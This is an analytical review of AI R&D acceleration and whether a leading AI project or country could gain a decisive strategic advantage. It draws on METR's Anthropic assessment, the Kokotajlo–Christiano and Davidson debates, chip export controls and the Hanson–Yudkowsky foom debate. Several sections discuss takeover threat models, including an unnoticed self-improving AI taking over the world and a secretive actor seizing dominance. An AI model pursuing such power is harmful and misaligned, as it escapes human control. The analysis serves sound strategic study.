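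AI models might also be improving faster for reasons other than AI's help with research. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, thought that AI was making researchers more productive, but probably not by enough to explain Mythos Preview. In June, Anthropic published data on its own use of AI in *When AI builds itself*. Tom's Hardware objected that the company had not separated the gains due to self-improvement from those due to more computing, more data and human-led research. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the report a "bait and switch" because it showed people coding faster with AI, not a system improving itself.

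### The pace of progress at Anthropic

The best available answer to that objection is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which appeared in November. METR worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. It saw data on training and computing capacity, reviewed results for unreleased models, and interviewed staff. METR could therefore measure how quickly the models improved, whereas the other figures mostly measure the work that went into them.

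The Argentine newspaper Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports that progress on Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores has been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It also gives METR's overall estimate that progress was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and concluded that growth in computing did not explain it. On those figures, the use of AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Researchers still used the models mainly as assistants, although METR saw signs that autonomous contributions could soon matter more.

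Including recent unreleased models raises the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that public models alone could support the case for a single step up at Mythos Preview and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress, but that this case no longer works once the internal models are included. He also notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

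METR has substantial doubts about the estimate. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate how much the models have improved. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, in which case part of the doubling is a return to normal. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning because, according to METR, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations.

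Anthropic's reason for the redactions bears on whether a leading developer's gains spread to its rivals. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and might give others a roadmap for going faster. He evidently believes that rivals don't already know all of it.

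The uncertainty also affects whether anyone will notice an acceleration in time to respond. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold already. Such a threshold is of limited use if well-informed people can disagree about whether it has been crossed.

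### Whether the speed-up sustains itself

If one rival trails another by a fixed time, the ratio between their capabilities keeps growing only while the pace of progress keeps rising. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the current feedback from AI to AI progress is strong enough to keep that pace rising. They call an acceleration *self-sustaining* if better AI is enough to speed up AI progress without growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs.

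Their condition multiplies three quantities, and the acceleration sustains itself if the product is greater than 1:

return to research × research effort gained from capability × capability gained from efficiency > 1

The return to research is the ratio λ/β from the economists' model. Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the compute needed to train a model to a given level of ability. By one estimate, it has tripled every year. Cunningham and colleagues assume that research effort has also roughly tripled every year, so they set the return to 1.

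Researchers have measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Across past models, each tripling of training compute goes with a gain of about seven points, and the researchers assume that tripling efficiency has the same effect. There is almost no evidence on how much additional research effort each point provides, so they calculated how much it would have to provide, which is an increase of about 15%.

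Tripling efficiency adds seven points. If each point raises research effort by about 15%, seven points roughly triple it, enough to triple efficiency again in the same time. Above this threshold, each tripling is quicker than the last, even with the same people and computers.

The paper compares this with actual progress over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. AI had no clear effect on engineering productivity at the start of that period. If it now makes engineers four times as productive, each point has added about 9%. At that rate, tripling efficiency less than doubles research effort, so the feedback helps but would fade without more people and computing. AI would have had to multiply research effort by about twelve over those 16 points to reach the threshold.

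The authors call this calculation very rough. The fourfold figure comes from the kind of survey that METR distrusts, and it covers only engineering, which is one part of research. Both facts suggest that the real gain is below 9%. The calculation also combines a survey about Mythos Preview with a different model's score.

Other inputs could reverse the result. The paper lists a newer estimate in which the efficiency of the whole training process improves tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research effort still triples, the threshold falls to about 7%, so 9% is enough. But OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing spent on AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort is growing much faster than assumed while efficiency still triples, the threshold rises.

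The comparison is too sensitive to its inputs to settle the question, and the authors expect the gain per point to be rising.

METR's figure of a twofold speed-up shows that AI has raised the pace, but not whether the pace would keep rising by itself, because the figure compares two periods at a company whose computing and staff were not held fixed.

A real acceleration could also stop early because of the kind of bottleneck Thorstad describes. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to be better at some parts of model training than at others, which would produce "growth spurts" that end once the parts AI is worse at use most of the computing.

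Their calculation also leaves out the feedback loop in which higher output funds more research. They consider it self-evident that this already happens within AI companies. The loop matters for the gap between companies because each company keeps its own revenue, unlike a research tool that everyone can rent.

### How far AI is from human ability

METR's *time horizon* is the best-known measure that puts AI and people on one scale. METR times skilled people on a range of tasks, then finds the length of task that a model completes in 50% of attempts. Anthropic reported in June that METR had found a horizon of "at least" 16 hours for Mythos Preview, which was at the upper end of what METR could measure without new tasks.

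The horizon describes how hard a task is for a person, not how long the model works on it. In a passage that Ftrain reproduces, Anthropic compares an earlier horizon of nearly five hours with the use of Claude Code, its programming tool, where 99.9% of Claude's turns last less than about 42 minutes. Anthropic adds that the two figures are not directly comparable, because METR tests models without human interaction or real-world consequences, while in practice Claude stops to ask questions and users interrupt.

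This scale measures tasks by how long they take people, so no point on it marks where AI overtakes humans. For example, a person who spends 16 hours on a 16-hour task has succeeded. A rising horizon means that models can do more of the tasks people do, but a model that could do all of them would have no measurable horizon, whether it was slightly or vastly better than people.

Tests with a fixed human score also become less informative once a model gets nearly everything right, because a much better model gets almost the same score. CORE-Bench tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. According to Anthropic, AI systems scored about 20% in 2024 and saturated the test fifteen months later. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that tests meant to be challenging for years are now saturated in months.

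Direct contests between AI systems and humans can measure some of the distance beyond human level. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison of decisions in AI research, in which Claude models from 2025 beat human researchers 50% of the time and Mythos Preview beat them 64% of the time. On the Elo scale used for chess, a 64% win rate corresponds to a lead of 100 points. Larger leads are harder to measure, because it takes hundreds of contests to distinguish a 99% win rate, which corresponds to a lead of about 800 points, from a 99.9% win rate, which corresponds to about 1,200. Chess programs that have outgrown human opponents can play each other, with the rules determining who won, but comparing research decisions requires somebody to find out which one was better.

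The gap also differs from skill to skill. Cunningham and colleagues report that recent models generally outperform people who have had 8 to 40 hours on an optimisation problem, yet solve few complex debugging problems. They think acceleration is more likely at first in "narrow" capabilities such as software and mathematics, where answers are easy to check, than in the "broad" capabilities that determine economic output. AI could then become far better than people at improving algorithms while remaining worse at messier work.

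### How far apart AI systems are

Faster progress at Anthropic increases its time lead only if its rivals speed up less. OpenAI also reports heavy use of AI in its research, but the two companies have not published comparable estimates of how much this speeds them up. Most of the available comparisons between companies are therefore of released models.

One of these is the Arena leaderboard, where people vote between answers from two models and the votes produce Elo ratings. Stanford HAI gives the ratings for March 2026:

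| Company | Rating |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,503 |
| xAI | 1,495 |
| Google | 1,494 |
| OpenAI | 1,481 |
| Alibaba | 1,449 |
| DeepSeek | 1,424 |

The top four models are within 22 points of each other, which means voters would prefer Anthropic's model to OpenAI's about 53% of the time. They would prefer it to DeepSeek's about 61% of the time. These small gaps support the common view that somebody is always close behind the leader. But the votes measure which answer people like better, and two models can give equally pleasing answers to ordinary questions while differing greatly on hard research problems.

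Stanford HAI also compares closed models with *open-weight* ones, which anyone can download and run. The best closed model led the best open-weight model by 3.3% in March 2026, up from 0.5% in August 2024. If these are percentages of Arena ratings, 3.3% is about 48 points, which means voters would prefer the closed model about 57% of the time. The percentage means little because the zero point of an Elo scale is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would reduce the lead to 2% without changing any votes. The change over time is more informative, because the gap had nearly closed and then widened again.

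Public leaderboards also leave out models that companies have not released. METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace rose when METR included internal models, so a company's best system can be well ahead of the one that voters see. The public gap understates the leader's lead if the leader waits longer than its rivals to release models, and overstates it if the rivals wait longer.

The size of the gap also depends on whether one measures it in points or in time. Suppose the leading score on the Epoch index rises by 15 points a year and a follower is four months behind. The follower is then 5 points behind. If both companies double their pace and the follower is still four months behind, the gap is 10 points. If the gap is still 5 points, the follower is only two months behind. The same gaps can also be expressed as the extra training computing the follower would need to reach the leader's score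 with its existing methods, using the relationship that Cunningham and colleagues estimate:

| Pace (points a year) | Time lead | Gap in points | Extra computing needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 4 months | 5 | 2.2 times |
| 30 | 4 months | 10 | 4.7 times |
| 30 | 2 months | 5 | 2.2 times |

A report that followers are "still four months behind" and a report that the gap has doubled can both be true of the same two companies. The simple model of two systems on one curve predicts the middle row if progress speeds up because capability is rising.

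The practical value of a point on the index also varies. Cunningham and colleagues think the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If each point is worth more than the last, even a constant gap in points becomes a growing gap in what the two systems can do. The researchers warn that companies with relatively small differences in technical skill could end up with large differences in effective capability and power.

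Differences in computing power may widen the gap even when companies know the same methods. A study by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, which the paper cites, found that better algorithms multiplied the efficiency of the first stage of training by 2.5 a year for models at the largest scale, but by only 1.5 a year for small ones. At those rates, efficiency would grow almost 16-fold in three years for a developer at the frontier and about 3.4-fold for one working at small scale. Cunningham and colleagues offer a possible reason why this difference need not last. Developers may have found algorithms that suit large models because they expected to build them, and a developer short of computing power would have more reason to look for algorithms that work well with little of it.

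## Leads between AI projects and countries when ideas spread

Unlike the two AI systems in the earlier examples, real AI projects learn from each other through *diffusion*, the spread of methods and technology from the people who discover them to everyone else by publication, trade, copying or theft. If diffusion is fast enough, nobody stays far ahead for long, however strong the returns to research are. In a 2019 essay, Kokotajlo tried to show that a single project could gain a decisive strategic advantage anyway.

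### Kokotajlo's argument

Kokotajlo starts from Christiano's picture of an Industrial Revolution that runs 10 to 100 times as fast. He claims that at several points in the last 300 years, a country 30 years technologically ahead of everyone else could have conquered the world. The lead needed for dominance would shrink to 3 years if progress were 10 times as fast, and to 0.3 years (less than four months) if it were 100 times as fast. Leads of that size are fairly common in technology today, so an AI project could plausibly have one when takeoff begins. The project would then have to keep its lead for a few years.

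Kokotajlo thought that a leading project could stay ahead by withholding its own discoveries while using everybody else's public ones. He expected leaks and spying to increase only slightly as research sped up, because people would still work in human institutions with more or less the same internet. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project, the American atomic bomb project, and still took four more years to make its own bomb. The leader also wouldn't have to sell its discoveries to survive. DeepMind was losing something like a billion dollars a year for its parent company at the time, and Kokotajlo saw no reason why a rich company or a government couldn't fund a secretive project for five years or so.

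England tried to keep its early industrial technology to itself but failed, because spies and entrepreneurs smuggled blueprints and expertise out of the country. Kokotajlo answers that secrets leak much more from a whole economy than from one AI project, and that England would have had to keep its secrets for decades.

In his scenario, the leading AI companies "go quiet" early in the takeoff. Leaks and sales cut the frontrunner's one-year lead to six months about halfway through. He says six months would then be like 15 to 150 years during the Industrial Revolution. This seems to be a slip, since progress 10 to 100 times as fast would make it like 5 to 50 years. By his 30-year standard, a six-month lead is enough only if progress is at least 60 times as fast as during the Industrial Revolution.

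### The historical comparisons

The claim about 30-year leads rests mostly on military history. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, after iron-hulled steamships appeared, and those ships were obsolete a decade or so later. Newer planes in a dogfight with planes from 30 years earlier would be limited only by their ammunition. Kokotajlo also imagines all of 1939 Germany arriving in 1910, and guesses that it would be about 400 Elo points stronger than the entire world of that year, enough to win about 90% of the time.

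These examples show that weapons become outdated quickly, but a country needs more than better weapons to conquer the world. One reader objected that 1939 Germany depended on imports that the world of 1910 could not supply in sufficient quantity or quality, so its tanks would have run out of fuel. Kokotajlo replied that Germany would have conquered western Europe before then, or reorganised its economy within a year or two. The same reader noted that when the United States invaded Afghanistan, most of the serious weapons there came from a war that had ended in 1989, yet the invasion was still a political defeat. Kokotajlo accepted the example but wasn't sure what it implied for AI.

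The comparisons also involve whole countries, whereas a company 30 years ahead in one product would still need materials and parts from companies that were not. A project with a billion dollars a year is about one hundred-thousandth the size of the world economy, so it would have to double about 17 times to match the rest. Kokotajlo thinks income is a poor measure of how close anyone is to taking over. Cortés had less than a hundred-thousandth of Mexico's income and population when he landed, and he ruled it three years later. But if small groups can take over that way, a 30-year lead over the world is the wrong thing to measure, and the calculation that produced 0.3 to 3 years is much less relevant.

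### A lead in ideas and a lead in time

Kokotajlo used a toy model to answer a common objection, that a project would have to innovate faster than the rest of the world combined to gain a lead. In the model, several projects look for ideas, and whoever finds one either publishes it or withholds it. Each project can use all the public ideas plus the ones it has withheld, and the more ideas it can use, the faster it finds new ones. Because the leader can use whatever the others publish, it can have the most ideas even if the rest of the world finds far more than it does. It only has to withhold more ideas than any single rival.

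In the model, the leader's advantage in ideas grows, which answers the objection. But in a later review of his essay, Kokotajlo found that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. As far as he could tell, none of his critics had noticed the mistake.

If every project keeps all its ideas secret, the time lead stays the same, as it did for the two AI systems on one curve. Kokotajlo compares the projects to identical cars that accelerate onto a motorway three seconds apart. He considers it more realistic that 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public sources, which is like a strong wind pushing both cars. The distance between them still grows a little, but the second car takes much less time to cover it.

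Suppose the leader is 30 ideas ahead and the follower gains 10 ideas a year, so the time lead is three years. Later the leader is 60 ideas ahead, but the follower gains 100 a year. The lead in ideas has doubled, but the time lead has fallen to 0.6 years.

This might seem harmless, because in Kokotajlo's argument the time lead needed for dominance shrinks as well. The same numbers show why it isn't:

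| | Before the speed-up | After a tenfold speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas the follower gains per year | 10 | 100 |
| Leader's lead in ideas | 30 | 60 |
| Leader's time lead | 3 years | 0.6 years |
| Time lead needed for dominance | 30 years | 3 years |
| Lead in ideas needed for dominance | 300 | 300 |

Thirty years at 10 ideas a year and three years at 100 ideas a year both produce 300 ideas, so the requirement is no easier to meet. The essay compares today's three-year leads, which are 30 ideas each, with the three-year lead needed after the speed-up, which is 300 ideas. Kokotajlo writes in the review that keeping a three-year lead throughout a gradual takeoff is almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year lead would have been in the 20th century.

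### What remains of the argument

Kokotajlo still believes that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would probably be enough, and that such leads are common, but he has withdrawn the claim that the leader would probably keep its lead. A leader attracts talent and investment, collects data from more users, and can lobby for rules that hold back smaller competitors. He now thinks these advantages would have to be very strong to outweigh the automatic shortening of the time lead.

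He also suggests that takeoff could be uneven. He thinks that if a single company did 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years, that would probably be enough to give it a decisive strategic advantage.

Toy numbers give a rough idea of what this would take. Suppose that research worldwide initially produces 10 relevant ideas a year, that this pace doubles every year, and that one company keeps all its ideas secret. If the company finds 30% of the ideas, it is 300 secret ideas ahead after about six years, when research is about 70 times as fast as at the start. If it finds only 10%, research must speed up more than 200 times before it has that lead, which is outside Christiano's range of 10 to 100. If every secret gets out after one year, even the company with a 30% share needs a speed-up of about 140 times. The lead therefore depends on both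 the company's share of ideas and its ability to keep them secret for years. The figure of 300 is based on the 30-year comparison, so it is open to all the same doubts.

Christiano doubted from the beginning that a secretive company could hold on to such a share. He argued that AI companies depend on computers, energy, data and private innovations that they have to buy from others. A company that refused to sell its best technology would earn less and fall behind those that sold theirs. Kokotajlo replied that projects can live off investors for years, but he acknowledged that in an extremely fast-growing economy, the investors who could afford the leading project one year might be far poorer than those who could afford it the next.

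A company can avoid part of this problem by selling the use of a technology without revealing how it works, as Google does with its search algorithms. A government can avoid more of it, because it can tax the whole growing economy to fund a project that sells nothing.

Christiano agreed that a major world power could pull ahead of the others technologically and eventually win a war easily, and that this would take less and less time as progress accelerated. He objected to the idea that a company could do the same. He argued that a project with more computing than everybody else combined would already need a large share of the world's spending, and he would then call it a coalition of states. Kokotajlo had only meant that the project would have more computing than any other single project. Their views were closer than they first appeared, but they still disagreed about companies, and that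 is the disagreement that matters for the common view, which is about projects.

### Whether one country could outgrow the rest

In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025), Tom Davidson asks whether the country that leads in AI could come to produce nearly all of the world's output through economic growth alone, without attacking anyone. He calls the piece speculative and says he holds its conclusions lightly.

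Davidson expects growth to keep accelerating once AI and robots can do all kinds of work, because output can then be turned into more labour, which produces more output. He notes that most economists don't expect this. At today's growth of 3% a year, an economy 50% larger than another is 14 years ahead. If both economies eventually double every two years and the larger one is still 14 years ahead, it is seven doublings ahead. It is then 128 times as large and has more than 99% of their combined output.

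The United States produces about 25% of world output, which is too little to outgrow the rest of the world if the other countries trade with one another and so grow as a single economy with 75%. If growth is hyperbolic, with each economy's growth rate proportional to its size, the larger bloc initially grows three times as fast. By the time the bloc has doubled, the United States has grown by only a fifth, and its share of world output has fallen to about 17%.

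By the same calculation, a country with more than half of world output can stop trading with everyone else and still increase its share. If it starts with 60%, it has 67% by the time its output has doubled and 75% by the time its output has quadrupled. It may not have to stop trading, because the other countries know this and it can insist on terms that let it keep pulling ahead.

Davidson offers two ways of getting past 50% of world output. The first is for one country to outgrow the rest. Britain's share rose eightfold between 1500 and 1900, and if American output grew eightfold relative to everyone else's, the United States would have about 72%. This is a generous comparison, since Britain rose only from 1% to 8% and took four centuries to do it. The second is for several countries to form a bloc. By his figures, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia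 together have about 50.5%, so losing any one of them would end the majority.

Davidson then considers several objections, including that no country can make advanced computer chips alone. The United States would have to rediscover everything known to ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade might cut output everywhere to a third, but shares of world output would not change, and an economy that doubles every year or faster would soon recover. Another objection is that if 51 people out of 100 can leave the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 can later do the same, so nobody should want to set the precedent. Davidson answers that a shared ideology might hold a bloc together, and that a government can stop part of its own country from breaking away.

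He has no such answer to the spread of ideas. Japan and China grew very quickly in the 20th century by adopting technologies that others had worked hard to discover. In AI, OpenAI made similar systems much easier to build just by announcing o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. Developers can also train models on the answers of a model they pay to use, and anyone who buys a robot can take it apart to learn how it works.

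Businesses in the leading country would also want to sell their AI abroad. AI that can design and plan is most valuable where there are factories, workers and raw materials, and most of those are outside the United States. American AI systems would, for example, show German workers how to make robots in German factories, and those robots would then build the next generation there. If several American companies competed for the business, the German firms might keep most of the profits. To prevent this, the American government would have to ban sales that make Americans richer.

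Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large, coordinated effort to stop ideas from spreading. He can imagine a government making that effort after a small group had seized power, or a US-led bloc making it to outgrow authoritarian countries. The lead might still be temporary, because the others would catch up once the leader reached the limits of technology. He suggests that the leader could make its lead permanent by first claiming most of the sun's energy, of which less than a billionth reaches the Earth.

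Davidson thinks it unlikely, but surprisingly plausible, that a single company could do the same. The company would need a monopoly on the best AI, and would have to acquire more machines, buildings and other physical capital than the rest of the world before the monopoly ended. The world has about $400 trillion of such capital. If the company started with $1 trillion and had nine months, its capital would have to double every month. Davidson estimates that the doubling time soon after AI reaches human level would be about a year. He later came to think the company's chances were better than this suggests, because it would have even more capable AI by the time the race for capital mattered.

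A company could prevent diffusion more easily than a country could, because it can decide not to sell. But it would need the cooperation of suppliers such as ASML, which could wait six months and deal with the runner-up instead.

### Whether copying speeds up too

Kokotajlo disagreed with Davidson about how difficult it would be to stop ideas from spreading, arguing that people leak, spy and take products apart at human speed. If one country's technology is advancing 100 times as fast as usual, engineers elsewhere will still need about as long as before to work out how a new product was made, and by then it will be obsolete.

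In the toy model, suppose copying takes six months. The copier is 5 ideas behind at 10 ideas a year and 500 behind at 1,000 a year, which is well over the 300 needed for dominance. But if copying also becomes 100 times as fast, it takes less than two days, and the copier is still only 5 ideas behind.

Davidson saw no reason why copying would speed up less than invention, since someone who copies a product begins with more clues. He was imagining followers with their own AI systems or access to the leader's, while Kokotajlo was imagining unaided people. Davidson then conceded that if AI progressed as quickly as in *AI 2027*, a country using AI six months out of date might well be too slow. He estimated that the leader's advantage would be like having 1,000 times as many researchers, each thinking four times as fast. He still expected followers to get equally good AI once the burst of software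 progress ended, and to have time to catch up if industrial growth took many more years.

That concession depends on progress so fast that it hardly counts as gradual. In a slower takeoff, six-month-old AI is not much worse than the best AI, and a follower can use it to copy what the leader makes. Kokotajlo's point about human speed applies much more strongly to people who have no capable AI.

Historical evidence on the speed of copying is mixed. The economists Comin and Mestieri measured the spread of 25 technologies in 139 countries over about two centuries. New technologies now arrive in poor countries sooner than they used to, and the internet reached them only about six years after it reached rich countries. But the gap between rich and poor countries in how intensively they use a technology after it arrives has been growing.

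Kokotajlo also argued that secrets would be easier to keep once AI systems do the research, because no human would need to know the important ones and a human spy couldn't get a job among AI systems in a data centre. He expected it to be easy to stop the AI systems from leaking, and thought the leading country would also be much harder to hack. Davidson agreed that spying and hacking would decline, but thought they account for only a small part of how ideas spread, and that selling products and publishing results matter more.

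Both may be right, but the argument about leaks becomes relevant late in a gradual takeoff. By Anthropic's count, people were involved in all of its research in August 2026. As long as people direct the work, they know its secrets, and they could keep directing it for most of a takeoff that lasts several years.

### How much followers owe to the leader

A follower may stay close to the leader because it is good at research or because it is good at copying, and the difference shows only when there is nothing left to copy. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) describes this with a simple equation in which the follower advances each month by its own research plus a fixed fraction of the gap. As the gap closes, the follower has less to copy and has to rely more on its own research.

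If the leader stops, a follower six months behind needs more than six months to catch up. In the constant-speed version of the model, a follower that gets 80% of its progress from diffusion takes 12 months. If the leader's existing ideas also stopped spreading, the follower would need about 29 months.

Nobody has measured the 80%. Gan inferred it from judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Kokotajlo, which put the follower's lag at four to eight months and its catch-up time at about a year. A four-month lag would make the share 94%, and an eight-month lag would make it 58%. Under any of these figures, today's lead of a few months looks small but could grow quickly if the leader found a way to keep its ideas to itself.

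Followers can also catch up without copying. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) finds that developers improve most in the abilities where their previous model lagged behind. This may be because a weak model has easier improvements left to make, rather than because ideas spread from rivals. Among developers whose previous models were equally good, those facing a stronger rival did not go on to release better models. Convergence on a leaderboard is therefore poor evidence that secrets are leaking.

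### What speeds up or slows down diffusion

Secrecy protects a lead only if the secrets are important. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compares 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It attributes 80% to 90% of the performance of the best models to the amount of computing used in training. Over the period, that amount grew about 5,000-fold, while methods shared across the industry made computing only 7.5 times as effective. Methods private to one company mattered much more for smaller models, where some developers were up to 61 times as efficient as others. The paper concludes that no company or country is likely to stay dominant without better access to computing.

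The study's estimates for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, the companies with the most to keep secret, are too uncertain to distinguish their efficiency from that of small developers. The study also leaves out reasoning models, and its data end before AI was doing much AI research. Anthropic's refusal to let METR publish what is driving its recent speed-up suggests that the company thinks its methods are now worth protecting.

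*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) argues that cheaper models will catch up in the long run as long as some progress is shared, though private innovations could slow followers down substantially. They may still catch up too late to prevent a decisive lead.

A company that releases a model's weights spreads more technology than one that sells access, because others get the model itself rather than only its answers. Competition between sellers can also help technology spread. A single company with the best AI could refuse to let foreign customers use it to copy American products, but if two companies have similarly good AI, customers can go to whichever is less strict.

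On balance, all this has kept countries close so far. The Next Web (2026), drawing on Stanford HAI's AI Index, reports that private investment in AI last year was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, while the best models of the two countries were 2.7% apart. The investment figures leave out government money, and the percentage has the same problem as other percentages of leaderboard scores. Still, the US lead is surprisingly small given that its private investment was 23 times China's.

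People who change jobs take what they know with them, and rules about publications or exports do little to stop this. The Next Web reports that migration of AI talent to the United States has collapsed. This could narrow the American lead, because fewer foreign researchers bring in ideas, or protect it, because fewer people learn American methods and take them home. The number of migrants is not enough to determine which effect is larger.

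A follower could in principle gain years of work at once through espionage. One reader of Kokotajlo's essay thought a slower team might need more than three years to learn to use stolen code as skilfully as the people who wrote it, while another expected AI to speed up that learning along with everything else. The follower would also need enough chips to run what it stole.

Chips are harder to copy than ideas, and recent policy mostly concerns chips. In 2019 Kokotajlo thought AI progress came mainly from rare, talented people talking face to face. He has since told Time that computing is "arguably the single biggest driver of AI progress", which is closer to Christiano's reply to him. In Gan's model, once the leader halts, a follower six months behind with as much computing as the leader catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12. Anthropic, which has a commercial interest, argues that China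 could catch up with or even overtake the United States by using American computing.

The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022, and Chinese companies have responded by renting chips in other countries. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that rented access could make up a quarter of China's AI computing by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027 (Singh, *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*).

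On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a rule requiring exporters to get a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that gives Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power (The Legal 500, *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0*, 2026). The threshold is equivalent to about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The rule also requires licences for exports to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, where the department sees a high risk that chips will go on to China illegally.

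Smuggling may already have weakened the older controls. Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026) reports that Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing to Chinese customers, is suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Singh also reports a social media post by Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claiming that DeepSeek and three other Chinese companies built their latest models with Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States doesn't allow them to buy. If he is right, the small gap between American and Chinese models is weak evidence of how China would do under effective controls.

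## How abilities pass between AI systems

A follower can sometimes acquire a leader's abilities without understanding the ideas behind them. AI systems are software, so people can copy one or train another to imitate it. The premise that a leader creates new abilities faster than others can acquire them is therefore harder to defend when the others are AI systems than when they are people. How much harder depends on how well AI systems can share what they have learned, which people were debating before today's language models existed.

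### The 2008 dispute

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints blog posts, mostly from late 2008, in which the two disagreed about whether a single AI could outgrow everyone else. Yudkowsky thought an unnoticed AI might within weeks grow powerful enough to take over the world. Hanson expected AI systems, their owners and the surrounding economy to improve together.

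One point of disagreement was whether AI systems could trade what Yudkowsky called "cognitive content". He meant the finished products of learning, such as concepts, not the data an AI learns from. In 2008 a programmer could get a database of chess games for a new chess program, but nobody sold ready-made chess understanding that would work in any program.

Yudkowsky expected this to remain true for a long time. Suppose two AIs that run the same code both see an apple for the first time. Each forms its own concept of the apple and builds further ideas on it, so their thoughts are effectively in different languages. Someone would have to design a special language before the AIs could exchange thoughts, and this would be much harder if they had different designs. It would usually be simpler to give the second AI the same data and let it learn for itself, especially as computing became cheaper.

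For the same reason, he thought improvements to an AI's code would be hard to trade. An AI can change its own code much more easily than it can sell the change to an AI with different code. A new general-purpose algorithm might be worth selling, but an AI that could understand and install one could already do AI research, so takeoff would probably have begun before there was a market for such algorithms. The gains from self-improvement would therefore stay with the AI that made them. Even if AIs learned to share with one another, he thought the barrier to sharing with biological humans would be "essentially absolute".

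Hanson replied in "Shared AI Wins" that new technologies start out in a wide variety of styles and then converge on a few standard ones. He argued that AI designs were incompatible in 2008 because academics cared more about writing papers than about making real systems, whereas commercial developers try much harder to match standards. He also argued that human-level AI would need a huge amount of content, and that groups that share improvements usually beat loners who start from scratch.

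Earlier in his debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson had given the example of Douglas Engelbart, whose team showed the public the first computer mouse in 1968, along with hypertext and video conferencing. The team used its own tools to build better tools, much as a self-improving AI would. But it never built a widening lead over everyone else, and it broke up after losing most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson's explanation was that good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community. Yudkowsky thought that what the team produced did too little to increase its ability to improve further. This one failure is consistent with both explanations, so it doesn't show which is right.

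Hanson came to think the dispute was really about architecture, meaning a system's most important and least modular features. If AIs improve mainly by accumulating content that everyone shares, it is hard to see how one project could get vastly ahead. If they improve through deep insights into architecture, a single project might find those insights and keep them to itself. Twenty insights that each doubled a system's effectiveness would make it about a million times as effective, though Hanson thought even this would be nowhere near enough for Yudkowsky's scenario.

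Readers who returned to the debate about fifteen years later disagreed over who had been right on this point. Hanson correctly predicted that designs would converge. Nearly all leading systems are now neural networks, most of them built on a design called the transformer, and an improvement to the transformer can help with language, speech and images alike. But he was wrong about where the content would come from, because he admired Cyc, a project whose staff entered common-sense facts by hand, and today's language models learn from ordinary human writing and don't need Cyc's facts.

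Yudkowsky was closer to the truth about how AI systems would share abilities. Developers usually train a new language model from scratch, without importing what an older one has learned, and two companies' models can't directly swap concepts. Ordinary text, which every language model can read and write, turned out to be the nearest thing to his special language. Text passes on skills slowly and incompletely, but it works between models of any design.

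### Copying weights and methods

The most complete way to pass on an AI's abilities is to copy its *weights*, the numbers that a neural network adjusts during training. The copy can do everything the original can. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. A connection of ten gigabits a second can transfer that in about 27 minutes, however long the model took to train.

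To copy a model's weights, a follower must get the owner's permission or steal them. Open-weight models come with that permission, but they trail the best closed models. Copying a model also doesn't give the follower the staff, data and methods that produced it. A follower that copies the leader's best model catches up at first, but falls behind again when the leader finishes its next model, unless the follower can improve the copy equally fast.

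Weight copying helps the leader at least as much as it helps rivals. Once a company has trained one model to design chips well, it can run as many copies as its computing power allows, whereas no human organisation can copy its best employee. This advantage over people is permanent, but the advantage over another AI company lasts only until that company has a good model of its own to copy.

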